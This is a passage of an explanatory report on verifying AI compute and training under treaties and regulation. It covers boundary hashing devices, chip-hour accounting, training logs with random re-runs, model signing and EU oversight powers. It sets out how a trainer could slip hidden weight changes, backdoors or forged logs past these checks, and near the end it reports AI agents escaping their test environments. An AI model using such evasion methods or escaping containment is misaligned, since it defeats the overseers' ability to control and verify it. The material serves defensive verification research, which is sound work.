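second hash    answer 2, tokens 31–70     the next 110 packets
```

If the verifier picks the first hash, the operator has to supply both prompts, both answers and the positions of the tokens. It also has to keep the exact formatting around each token, because the hash covers that too.

The size of the group is a compromise between the number of hashes and the work needed to check each one. Hashing every packet separately produces an enormous number of hashes, but each check needs only a short re-run. Checking a single hash for a whole month of traffic would require repeating a month of work.

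The hashes don't show what kind of data they cover, so the verifier can't tell where a file begins or ends. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a remedy in which the operator also lists the files sent in each period. The list is only a claim, but the verifier can check it by asking for the data behind the hashes. In this version, the re-runs take place in an isolated area of the operator's own building, and the confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form.

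A match shows that these answers left the data centre at the recorded time and that the declared model gives them for these prompts. The hashes of the incoming traffic also show when each prompt arrived, which makes it harder to invent a record, because an operator can't easily prepare an answer to a prompt it hasn't received. But it could send itself prompts whose answers it already has, so the verifier would presumably want some evidence that the customers are real.

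### Each side checks the other's processor

Two rival states would find it very hard to agree on a processor that both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

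Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side rely on its own processors. Only the verifier has to trust the processor that computes the hashes. The splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can check that this processor isn't secretly sending out customer data as well. The operator can recompute the hashes from its own records and would notice anything extra.

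The verifier's processor could still send a message by varying when it sends the hashes. The operator therefore adds its own device, which holds the hashes briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The verifier might fear that this device alters the hashes, so a second splitter behind it lets the verifier's processor compare the released hashes with the originals.

Both sides still have to trust the splitters and the isolators, which let light through in only one direction. These parts contain no logic that could run secret instructions, and either side can examine one in a laboratory.

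These comparisons can show that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is cheating or a faulty part. If every fault counts as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. But if the operator can always blame the equipment, the checks deter nobody. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, but doesn't specify the procedure.

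### Storage, speed and cost

Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on a data centre with 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. They assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, which is very wasteful:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB per second.

Over a year this comes to about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB), which would fill the €22.5 million of hard drives mentioned earlier. If the device hashed each packet separately, the verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes of hashes. With 150 packets per hash, the hashes take up only about 1.3 petabytes, which fits on 48 drives costing around €24,000.

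Larger groups also protect the customers' privacy. A language model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 options, so if a verifier received one hash per token and could predict the formatting, it could guess the answers as easily as the Social Security numbers in the first section. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover up to seven tokens of ordinary text from a hash within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

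For the hashing they suggest an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after buying it. An attacker at the factory can't know what the user will build, which makes sabotage harder. Twelve hashing circuits would take up about 13% of an FPGA costing around $4,000 and could process 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 that the example data centre sends out. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to time-stamp trades, and the German exchange has installed dozens of these devices. Releasing packets at fixed times would delay them by perhaps 10 to 100 milliseconds, which someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice.

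Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the team's time. It would need only one server to run a model, one hashing device and one server for checks. So far they have published only a specification and a feasibility study. They mention a Python simulation that processed 39 megabits per second, about 8,000 times too slow for their example. They argue from other people's tests of similar components that a real device would be fast enough, but say that the complete system still needs testing and that security specialists still need to try to defeat it.

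Sampling could be a bigger problem than speed. One copy of the 810 GB model would be about 1/128,000 of a month's traffic from this data centre. A set of 3,200 random challenges is 96% likely to expose an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, but would include part of that copy only about 2.5% of the time. A verifier would probably also need a less compute-intensive check that covers all the stored data, such as a program in the trusted cluster that recomputes every hash and looks for anything that doesn't resemble an ordinary answer.

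### Evidence from chips and network cards

AI chips could produce similar evidence themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates recording the size of a computation or the number of hours the chip was active. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes certificates that identify the code and data used to produce a model. To prevent the operator from withholding a certificate, each chip could keep count of the certificates it issues.

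Such a chip can record what it calculates, while a device at the data centre's boundary provides evidence only of what goes in and out. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware, despite the security flaws described earlier.

Some network cards can already produce a report that a server can use to check that the card is genuine and runs the proper software. NVIDIA documents this feature for its ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards. The report doesn't cover the data that pass through the card or the work of the AI chips. *TNIC* (2025) presents a research design for a card that also authenticates messages, so that a third party can check later who sent them. The card also can't send conflicting versions of a message to different recipients. A verifier would still have to trust the hardware inside the card.

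```
                 AI chips            network cards         boundary device
both must trust  chip and firmware   card and its maker    optical parts
evidence of      work on each chip   card's own state;     data entering
                                     in TNIC, messages     and leaving
readiness        security unsolved   reports exist;        specification,
                                     TNIC is research      no prototype
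```

The boundary device could probably be ready before a secure new generation of AI chips, because its parts are already on sale and it works with existing data centres. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has shown that a complete system can meet these design goals.

Monitoring the connections inside a data centre would reveal more about training, and Cankaya and colleagues are preparing a separate paper on this. But these connections carry far more data. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one connection between servers can carry around 100 GB per second, more than twice what the entire example data centre sends out. Connections between individual chips carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary technology, so adding a monitoring device there would require changing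 the hardware.

### An account of chip-hours

An undeclared training run takes up computing time even if its results never leave the building. Once the verifier has checked the register of chip activity proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the hours left over are an upper bound on undeclared work:

undeclared chip-hours ≤ available chip-hours − verified chip-hours.

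*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests proving the same thing without disclosing the work. The developer would prove that none of its computations contributed to a forbidden run and that they add up to the data centre's full capacity.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Programs never reach a chip's full speed, so the verifier has to assume some utilisation, the share of the maximum that the program achieves. At 50%, which is common in training, the run needs

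10²⁵ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 50%) ≈ 5.56 million chip-hours.

The developer also declares 900,000 chip-hours spent on answering customers. At 2,000 tokens per second, this corresponds to about 6.5 trillion tokens, and the hashes from the boundary device can help confirm that the answers left the building. The account for a 30-day month is then:

```
available: 10,000 chips × 720 hours     7,200,000
verified training run                  −5,560,000
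verified answers to customers            −900,000
upper bound on undeclared work            740,000
```

The remaining hours equal about 1,030 chips running all month. At the same utilisation, they would cover about four training runs the size of GPT-3's. This might be acceptable under a treaty that covers only the largest runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on the use of thousands of chips for several months. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same percentage would leave more than 10,000 chips unaccounted for.

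The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If an honest developer's program achieved only 45%, the training run took about 6.17 million chip-hours, including over 600,000 that the developer can't account for. If a dishonest developer achieved 55%, it finished the declared run in 5.05 million chip-hours and had 1.25 million left for secret work, far more than the supposed upper bound. The verifier therefore has to assume the highest realistic utilisation, and may have to help honest developers reach it.

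The error from sampling is small by comparison. If the records are of similar size and the verifier finds nothing wrong in 3,200 random challenges, it can be fairly confident that less than 0.1% of the declared work is false. That is about 6,500 chip-hours, less than a hundredth of the gap in the table. In this example, better estimates of utilisation would help much more than extra challenges.

Electricity meters could provide some of the missing information. They can show whether a server was switched on, and the pattern of its power use might show whether it was doing the declared kind of work. Estimating the number of operations from power use is harder, because power use also depends on the temperature, the number format and how often the chip fetches data from memory. One meter per chip would give the most precise results, but one per rack of servers would be much cheaper.

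The developer could also try to inflate the verified hours by running a computation once and declaring it several times, or by submitting a program with unnecessary calculations that were never carried out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests searching the records for near-duplicates and examining the code for calculations that don't affect the result. The paper says the second check is harder.

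## Autumn 2026: logs of every update with random checks

An account of chip-hours shows roughly how much work a data centre did, but not what happened in each training step. Three systems from 2026 combine commitments with random re-runs to check those steps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma describe a program that logs every update of the weights and repeats about one in a hundred during training. The other two, SciCheck and OVIG, have somebody else re-run parts of the training from saved checkpoints.

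Liu and Sharma intended their system for scientific papers rather than treaties. Reviewers can rarely afford to repeat a training run, so readers have to trust a paper's description of its data. The trainer pays for most of the checking, and anyone can inspect the resulting log on a public leaderboard.

### A record for every update

The program runs on the trainer's own machines. The verifier receives the starting weights and optimizer state, and later the log. For each update, the program does the following:

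1. It commits to the current weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. The trainer carries out the update, and the program commits to the new weights and state.
3. The program computes a pseudo-random number from these commitments, the previous record and a nonce for the run. The number decides whether it will check this update.
4. If so, it restores the old weights and state, repeats the update on the logged batch and compares the results. It checks a short fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one weight chosen at random.
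5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

As in the earlier schemes, the updates to check are chosen after the commitment. The key changes each time, so someone who steals the current key can't rewrite past records.

The toy network with one weight shows what the chain adds. Its log would look like this, with plain numbers in place of commitments:

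```
            weight before    batch     weight after
record 1          0          30, 50         20
record 2         20          10, 70         30
```

If the trainer makes a secret update between the two records that moves the weight from 20 to 24, record 1 ends at 20 but record 2 starts at 24. The verifier can see this mismatch without re-running anything. The trainer therefore has to hide the cheating inside a record, for instance by writing 10 and 30 when it used 10 and 70. Only a re-run exposes this, and the program re-runs only one update in 100.

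The careful substitutes 35 and 45 would still pass, because Liu and Sharma have no equivalent of Choi and colleagues' seed. But Liu and Sharma don't need the whole dataset before training starts, so the same kind of log might work for reinforcement learning. They haven't tested that, and the log would not show where each batch came from.

### A projection as a fingerprint

Hashing all the weights after every step is slow, so Liu and Sharma shrink each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed matrix with fewer columns (a projection), then hash only the result.

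Take a matrix with two rows of three weights, and a single fixed column containing 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3:

```
weights        calculation               fingerprint
4  1  3        (4 + 2 · 1 + 2 · 3) / 3        4
1  5  2        (1 + 2 · 5 + 2 · 2) / 3        5
```

The six weights are now reduced to two fingerprints, one for each row. If the trainer changes the 1 in the first row to 4, that row's fingerprint becomes 6. Changing any single weight changes its row's fingerprint because the fixed column contains no zeros. But two changes can cancel out. If the first weight in the original row rises by 2 and the second falls by 1, the row becomes 6, 0, 3 and its fingerprint is still 4, whereas a full hash of the matrix would change completely.

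If the fixed matrix has l columns, drawn at random and then adjusted to be at right angles to each other, a change that leaves a row's fingerprint intact must alter at least l + 1 of the row's weights. The trainer can still find such a change easily by solving a few linear equations, because the log includes the fixed matrix. A projection is therefore not binding in the way a hash is, but it forces a hidden change to spread over more weights, so a check of one random weight is more likely to hit it.

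Liu and Sharma use two methods besides projections. When the trainer releases a checkpoint, the program hashes all its weights in the ordinary way. For the optimizer state, it scrambles the numbers with fresh secret values at every step. Each round misses a difference at most half the time, so 20 rounds miss it less than once in a million. The verifier can't repeat this calculation later because the program discards the secret values.

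A projection could also tolerate small rounding differences between machines, since a tiny change in the weights changes it only slightly. Liu and Sharma want this property, but their procedure loses it by hashing the projected numbers. In their experiments they compare the numbers themselves and allow relative differences of about 1 in 100,000, which a verifier who has only the hashes can't do.

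### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem limits the chance that the verifier accepts a log with at least k false updates. Apart from a negligible term for broken cryptography, the limit is

(1 − p · g / n)ᵏ,

where p is the share of updates the program checks, n is the number of weights, and g is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change has to touch.

For a large model this guarantees very little. Suppose the model has 2.02 billion weights, the program checks 1% of updates, and a hidden change has to touch 401 weights. The guaranteed chance of catching a false update is then

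1% × 401 / 2,020,000,000 ≈ 1 in 500 million.

Even if all 100,000 updates in a run were false, the verifier could accept the log 99.98% of the time without contradicting the theorem. In this worst case, the trainer makes only tiny changes and fits each one to the fingerprint. Nobody has shown how much harm such changes could do, but over the whole run they could add up to 40 million altered weights.

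Cruder cheating, such as training on a different batch, is much easier to catch. It changes nearly all the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so any check of that update will detect it. By the sampling formula used throughout, a trainer who cheats this way on 300 updates escapes detection about 5% of the time, compared with 99% for a single update.

The trainer must also have only one attempt. Otherwise, it could abandon any run in which the program picked a false update to check, and start again. The verifier therefore registers each run's nonce and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that restarting would be impractical anyway, because at a check rate of 1% a cheater would need 100 full training runs on average. That is true only for a cheater with about 460 false updates, and one with a single false update would probably succeed on the first run.

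The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, secure hashes and signatures, and starting weights that contain no hidden information. The last assumption matters for fine-tuning, because the log doesn't cover what the original model learned.

### A program that the trainer must not be able to alter

Liu and Sharma's most doubtful assumption is that the trainer can't imitate the program, copy its code for other uses or change it unnoticed. The program holds the signing keys but runs on a computer that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma therefore obfuscate it, scrambling its code so that the trainer can run it but can't work out how it operates or find the keys. If the assumption is wrong, the trainer could sign a log of a training run that never happened, and someone who only reads logs couldn't tell.

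Liu and Sharma ran a small security test. They gave the AI model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid but false log, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this wasn't a professional audit and don't claim that the protection is complete. A company with good engineers, months of time and a licence at stake would be much harder to defend against. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's own code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering there "best-effort". Tampering with software can leave no physical damage, unlike an attack on Shavit's chips.

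A zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly could replace the obfuscation. The theorem allows this, but Liu and Sharma measured the overhead of the obfuscated version, and proofs would presumably be much slower.

The checking program also has to prevent the trainer from hiding data in the code of the training step. Software such as JAX and PyTorch can already turn a step into a self-contained program whose only inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The checking program extracts this self-contained program, measures its size and commits to it. A size limit then serves the same purpose as the 10,000-character limit that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests.

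### Looking up a text in the log

Because the log covers every update, a verifier can use it to check whether the model was trained on a particular text. For each batch, the program records a rolling hash of every sequence of L tokens. Suppose L is 3 and the tokens are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. Reading each sequence as a decimal number gives 314, 141 and 415. To get from 314 to 141, the program removes the leading 3, multiplies by 10 and adds 1. The actual hash uses a different base and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

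Liu and Sharma describe two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a text was in the training data, and could reveal that a developer trained on a test's questions. An exclusion query checks whether a text was absent, and could expose a false claim to have withheld it. For either query, the verifier hashes the text and looks for the hashes in the log, so proving absence doesn't require the sorted tree described earlier. The answer is only as reliable as the log, and the method misses passages shorter than L tokens.

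What a verifier can ask depends on what the developer discloses:

```
developer discloses           verifier can check
training data and weights     that training used the declared data,
                              and that a test text was absent
weights only                  that a test text was absent
access to answers only        nothing
```

In the last case, the verifier has no weights to compare with the log, so it can't tell whether the log belongs to the model that is answering.

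The rolling hashes also seem to reveal more than Liu and Sharma intend. In the example, someone who sees 314 and 141 can calculate

141 − 10 × 314 = −2,999 = 1 − 3 × 1,000,

which shows that the first token was 3 and the new one is 1. With the 100,288 different tokens in their experiments, a snooper would have to try each possible first token and see which one gives a valid new token. If the prime is large enough, usually only one will fit. Anyone who knows the base and the prime could then recover most of the training text, and a verifier needs both to search for anything. A developer with secret data should probably not publish this part of the log in its present form.

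### Tests with up to 2 billion parameters

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. They replaced, added or removed training sequences while the program checked 1% of updates. It detected the changes almost every time, at every amount that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. Unlike Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, it also caught added data. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run. If an attacker could fit all its poison into five updates, a 1% check would miss it about 95% of the time.

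In another test they took a finished model with 100 million parameters and tried to change its answers to certain texts while keeping its other answers and its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint exposed every altered model they report, even when they allowed only changes that should cancel out in the projection. In exact arithmetic such changes would not affect the fingerprint, so rounding errors presumably made them detectable, and a more careful attacker might avoid detection. The full hash of the released checkpoint would still catch such a swap.

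For the model with 2.02 billion parameters, split between two H100 GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory per GPU. Most of the extra time was spent copying the optimizer state to the computer's main memory and writing the log. The slowdown is smallest when the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for each other, because the copying can happen during the wait. In a short trial with a smaller model, the training losses were identical to the last bit with and without the program.

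The verifier needs no GPU. It can check the log on one ordinary processor core as the records arrive, without storing them all. The trainer doesn't have to keep checkpoints either, since the program finishes each check within moments. This saves a lot of storage, but without checkpoints nobody can re-run the old steps if someone later finds a way to break the obfuscation.

### SciCheck: segments drawn after each epoch

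SciCheck relies on a second researcher instead of a sealed program. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out that scientists usually try many settings before they know which ones work, so they can't commit to a procedure at the start of a project. SciCheck lets scientists experiment freely, then post a complete plan for the one run they want verified. The plan goes on a public ledger, which keeps rejected attempts as well as successful ones.

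The scientist saves checkpoints during that run and posts a Merkle root for each epoch. A random value that didn't exist when the root was posted, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will re-run. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the others. In the tests, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

The verifier repeats 50 training steps from each chosen checkpoint and divides the error by the distance the weights moved:

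error = ‖re-run end − committed end‖ / ‖re-run end − start‖.

The verifier decides how large an error to accept by training a reference model under the same plan and measuring how closely the results match when it reruns its own segments.

The verifier also uses the reference run for a second check, which compares gradient statistics. One statistic measures how far the numbers in a gradient agree in direction. If a cheater reverses the sign of a random share s of the numbers, this statistic falls to (1 − 2s)² of its original value, or 64% for s = 0.1 and 16% for s = 0.3. The verifier rejects anything below 40% of the value it computed itself. But a cheater can skip training and submit statistics copied from a genuine run, and none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at catching this.

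Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of network with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, in 1,620 runs. With ten segments per run, SciCheck caught every run with reversed gradients or falsified training examples. It rejected no honest runs for two of the network types and 4.4% for the third, an image classifier. Runs in which the scientist had skipped part of the training were harder to catch:

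```
share skipped       10%        30%       50%
runs accepted     31–47%      2–4%        0%
```

This is close to what random sampling would produce, since ten random segments all miss a skipped tenth of the run about 35% of the time. The verifier would need to check 29 segments to catch 95% of such runs. For the image classifier, though, the accepted error was sometimes as high as 0.84, because its calculations don't repeat exactly. One false run passed because the only suspicious segment in the sample was 70% genuine. A single tampered segment, which might be enough to insert a backdoor, had only a 1.5 to 12% chance of being selected.

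Checking the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole verification used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again. The reference run and the statistical check accounted for nearly all of it. The segment check alone was at least as accurate as both checks together, so a version that uses less compute and calibrates the tolerance on a short run might work nearly as well.

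Nguyen and colleagues didn't build the ledger. They also found two gaps in their protocol. If the verifier selects a fixed number of segments to check and reveals its choices epoch by epoch, the scientist can fake everything after the last selected segment. Giving each segment the same independent chance of selection would prevent this. The protocol also doesn't check that the segments form one continuous run ending at the submitted model, so a scientist could commit to one run and submit the model from another.

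### OVIG: a committee and a deposit

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, closes the second gap. The cloud provider commits to one sequence of checkpoints, with each segment ending at the checkpoint where the next begins. The first checkpoint must match the customer's model, and the last must match the model the provider returns. After training, a public random value selects segments for a committee to re-run and vote on.

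The committee sorts the gradient differences at the end of each segment by size and compares them with the honest range at 23 points, from near the smallest to the largest. This makes it harder to hide a large change in a small group of weights than if the differences were reduced to a single distance. In tests, an attacker added as much of a malicious gradient as the check allowed, in order to reverse answers about which the model was nearly undecided. With no check, it reversed 86% of its targets in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. With a plain distance like Jia and colleagues', it reversed all of them when the segments were 2,000 steps long. Under OVIG it reversed none. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. In an image classifier, all ten targeted answers changed while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

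The committee also detected every simpler deviation, such as leaving out a tenth of a batch or calculating with less precision. In these tests, on image, text and image-generation models, the committee checked every segment, but in actual use it would open only some. For a projected run of a million steps, with 5% of the segments opened, a provider with one false segment would go undetected 95% of the time.

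OVIG makes up for this with a deposit that the provider loses if it fails a check. With a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance that an honest provider fails by accident, the deposit plus the lost payment must exceed about 22 times what the provider saves by cheating. For the projected run, Su and colleagues put the deposit at $493 and the committee's costs at $6.20. But if a secret backdoor were worth $1 million to the provider, the deposit would have to be about $21 million. There may be no deposit large enough to deter a state that wants to hide a weapons project.

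Long segments keep the storage small. Saving the trained weights every 2,000 steps instead of after every step reduces the provider's storage in the projected run from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. These storage figures and the estimate of 14.3% extra computation are both for a run that trains only 24.9 million of Qwen's parameters.

### Three places to put the trust

```
             Training Witnesses   SciCheck             OVIG
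re-runs      sealed program, on   second scientist     committee, here
             trainer's GPUs                            with five members
stored       log of every         one epoch of         weights and state
             update               checkpoints, plus    every 2,000 steps
                                  chosen segments      or so
disclosed    log, first and       data, plan, chosen   data, settings,
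             last weights         segments             opened checkpoints
trusted      sealed program       second scientist     most of committee
```

SciCheck and OVIG require the trainer to show its data to whoever does the re-runs. A leading AI company would refuse to do this outside something like Shavit's trusted cluster. *Training Witnesses* avoids this requirement if the problem with the rolling hashes can be solved, but the verifier then depends on software run by the trainer it is checking.

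None of these tests comes close to the scale of the leading models. Liu and Sharma's largest model is about 1/200 the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and they trained it on two GPUs rather than thousands. They claim only that their system is ready for academic and open-weight projects. SciCheck's networks are thousands of times smaller still. Su and colleagues used a larger model but trained at most about a billion of its parameters, and only to measure how much honest gradients differ.

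A regulator could combine the approaches by having the trainer keep a few checkpoints alongside the log. A trusted cluster could then re-run some of the logged updates and compare the fingerprints. These re-runs might expose a trainer that had broken the sealed program and signed a false log.

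## 2025 to 2026: signed models and legal duties to produce records

Some developers publish signed hashes with their models, mainly so that users can detect tampered downloads. The same signatures could help a regulator identify files it wants to see later, but the regulator needs a legal power to make anyone produce those files.

### A signed list of files

The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes, and the developer signs the list. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

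With toy hashes from the first section, a signature file for a model of three files would look like this:

```
signature file
 ├─ evidence for checking: certificate, log entry, time
 └─ envelope
     ├─ list:  config.json       87
     │         tokenizer.json    18
     │         weights           13
     └─ signature over the list
```

If each file were signed separately, someone could combine files from different versions of a model and every signature would still be valid, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). Signing one list prevents this. The program can also hash a very large file in pieces. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, adds that other documents could use a root hash over the list as a single name for the model.

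A developer can sign a model with an ordinary secret key, but anyone who steals the key can sign in the developer's name. With the signing service Sigstore, the developer instead logs in with an existing account, for example at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The signature file includes the time of the entry and a proof that the log contains it.

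A user who downloads the model does the following:

1. The user states whose signature to expect, and the program checks that the signature is valid and belongs to that person or organisation.
2. If the developer used Sigstore, the program also checks the proof that the log contains the entry.
3. The program hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the signed list.

Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM language model, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. It failed because the signed list of files no longer matched the folder. Checking who signed the model matters just as much, since anybody can put a valid signature on a tampered model. The user has to know from another source whose name should be on it.

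### What a signature adds to a hash

A matching hash shows that two files are the same. A signature also shows who vouched for the file, and a log entry shows that they had done so by a certain date. None of this shows how the file was made. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates this with a copy of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue. Meta trained the model and NVIDIA signed this copy. The signature lets a user confirm that NVIDIA published exactly these files, but it isn't evidence of what Meta did during training.

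CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model: its hash, the process and inputs used to make it, and other properties, such as a test score. A developer can sign all three, but the user can check only the hash from the files. For the others, the signature shows who made the claim. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that signer less in future. This might work for a company that depends on its reputation, but it is a weak sanction against a developer hiding a serious violation.

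CoSAI also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which can't be right in general. A signature may help a company show that somebody else altered its model after release, but if the original model was dangerous, the signature also helps show that the company released it.

The date in the log is the date of signing. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise change the model between the end of training and its publication. A second signature at publication is also useful. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its signatures don't cover that earlier period.

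A public log also helps the signer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model in the company's name. The user's check fails if the signature isn't in the log, so the employee has to log it, where the company can find it. This requires the company to watch the log, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor it for their own names.

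The log helps a regulator detect a developer that commits to ten datasets and later opens only the most flattering one. If the developer has to use an agreed name and log, anyone can see all ten entries.

OMS was written for files that the developer intends to share, so it lists hashes without nonces, which would not hide a secret dataset. To keep the dataset hidden, a developer can compute a Merkle root with nonces, write the root into a short text file and sign only that file. The log then records the date of the commitment without revealing the data.

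Google (2023) acknowledged that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model, and proposed adding signed records of how it was built. Such records are still mostly at the planning stage. Sigstore's software reserves a place for further information about the model, but the project describes storing a model card (a standard description of a model) there as a future use.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers to record hashes of the software, training data and resulting weights during fine-tuning. The signed record comes from the machine, so a verifier does not have to rely only on the developer's account. The prototype works only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud, and no outsider had audited it. Aguirre and Millet overstate its use when they claim that a verifier could confirm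 the absence of copyrighted data and backdoors with it. Someone would still have to examine the data, and the paper lists poisoned datasets as an unsolved problem.

### Guidance for datasets

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers datasets in more detail. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed records of origin to photographs and videos. The guidance applies the same records to training data, software and models.

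A dataset in a single file gets one hash. For a dataset in many files, the record lists each file's address and hash. The developer can add separate lists for the training, test and evaluation parts, and for individual batches. These lists are useful because, as C2PA points out, an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data are divided or ordered, without changing any document.

A model's record can name its ingredients, which for a fine-tuned model are the original model and the new data. C2PA also suggests recording intermediate checkpoints, each with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as its ingredients. This produces a chain much like Jia and colleagues' training log, but without the settings and data order needed to repeat the training, unless the developer adds them. The guidance also doesn't include a procedure for doing so, and a developer could therefore sign a false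 chain just as easily.

One of the guidance's examples uses SHA-1 for a model's parameter file, while the others use SHA-256. Researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so SHA-1 is open to the same kind of trick as the twelve election predictions. The example is probably just there to illustrate the layout, but a developer that copied it would get a commitment that isn't reliably binding.

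### Who signs models today

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA says that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite models, but calls signing an experimental feature. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says Google's model site Kaggle is adopting it.

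These signatures don't all provide the same evidence. IBM's instructions use Sigstore, while NVIDIA's use a certificate that the user downloads from NVIDIA. Red Hat explains that only the Sigstore method adds a log entry, so NVIDIA's signatures apparently come without an independent date. They still protect users against a tampered copy on another website, but they would be less useful in a dispute about when NVIDIA had a particular file.

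All the documented examples are of published models. To check most of the claims in this field, an auditor would need a signed commitment to a secret training set, and none of the examples is one.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two ways to get information from providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these providers since 2 August 2026.

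Article 91, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Article 53 requires technical documentation of the model's design, its training, the computation used, and where the data came from, as well as a public summary of the training content. For models that pose systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties including evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity.

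Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. More detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS wrote that the draft rules would allow the Commission to require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

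A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can face a fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

It is less clear whether the Commission can demand a complete training set. The documentation required by Article 53 only has to describe the dataset, not include it, and CMS doesn't mention training data among the kinds of access in the draft. The Commission could argue that it needs the data to check whether the public summary is true. A provider might reply that samples would be enough.

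The Commission began using these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies. Some requests concerned safety and outside testing, and others went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

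In November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If nobody recorded what the agents did, a legal power to demand records is of little use.

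### State law and hashes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. If a developer removes confidential passages from a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't require independent audits or create a general right to inspect weights or training data.

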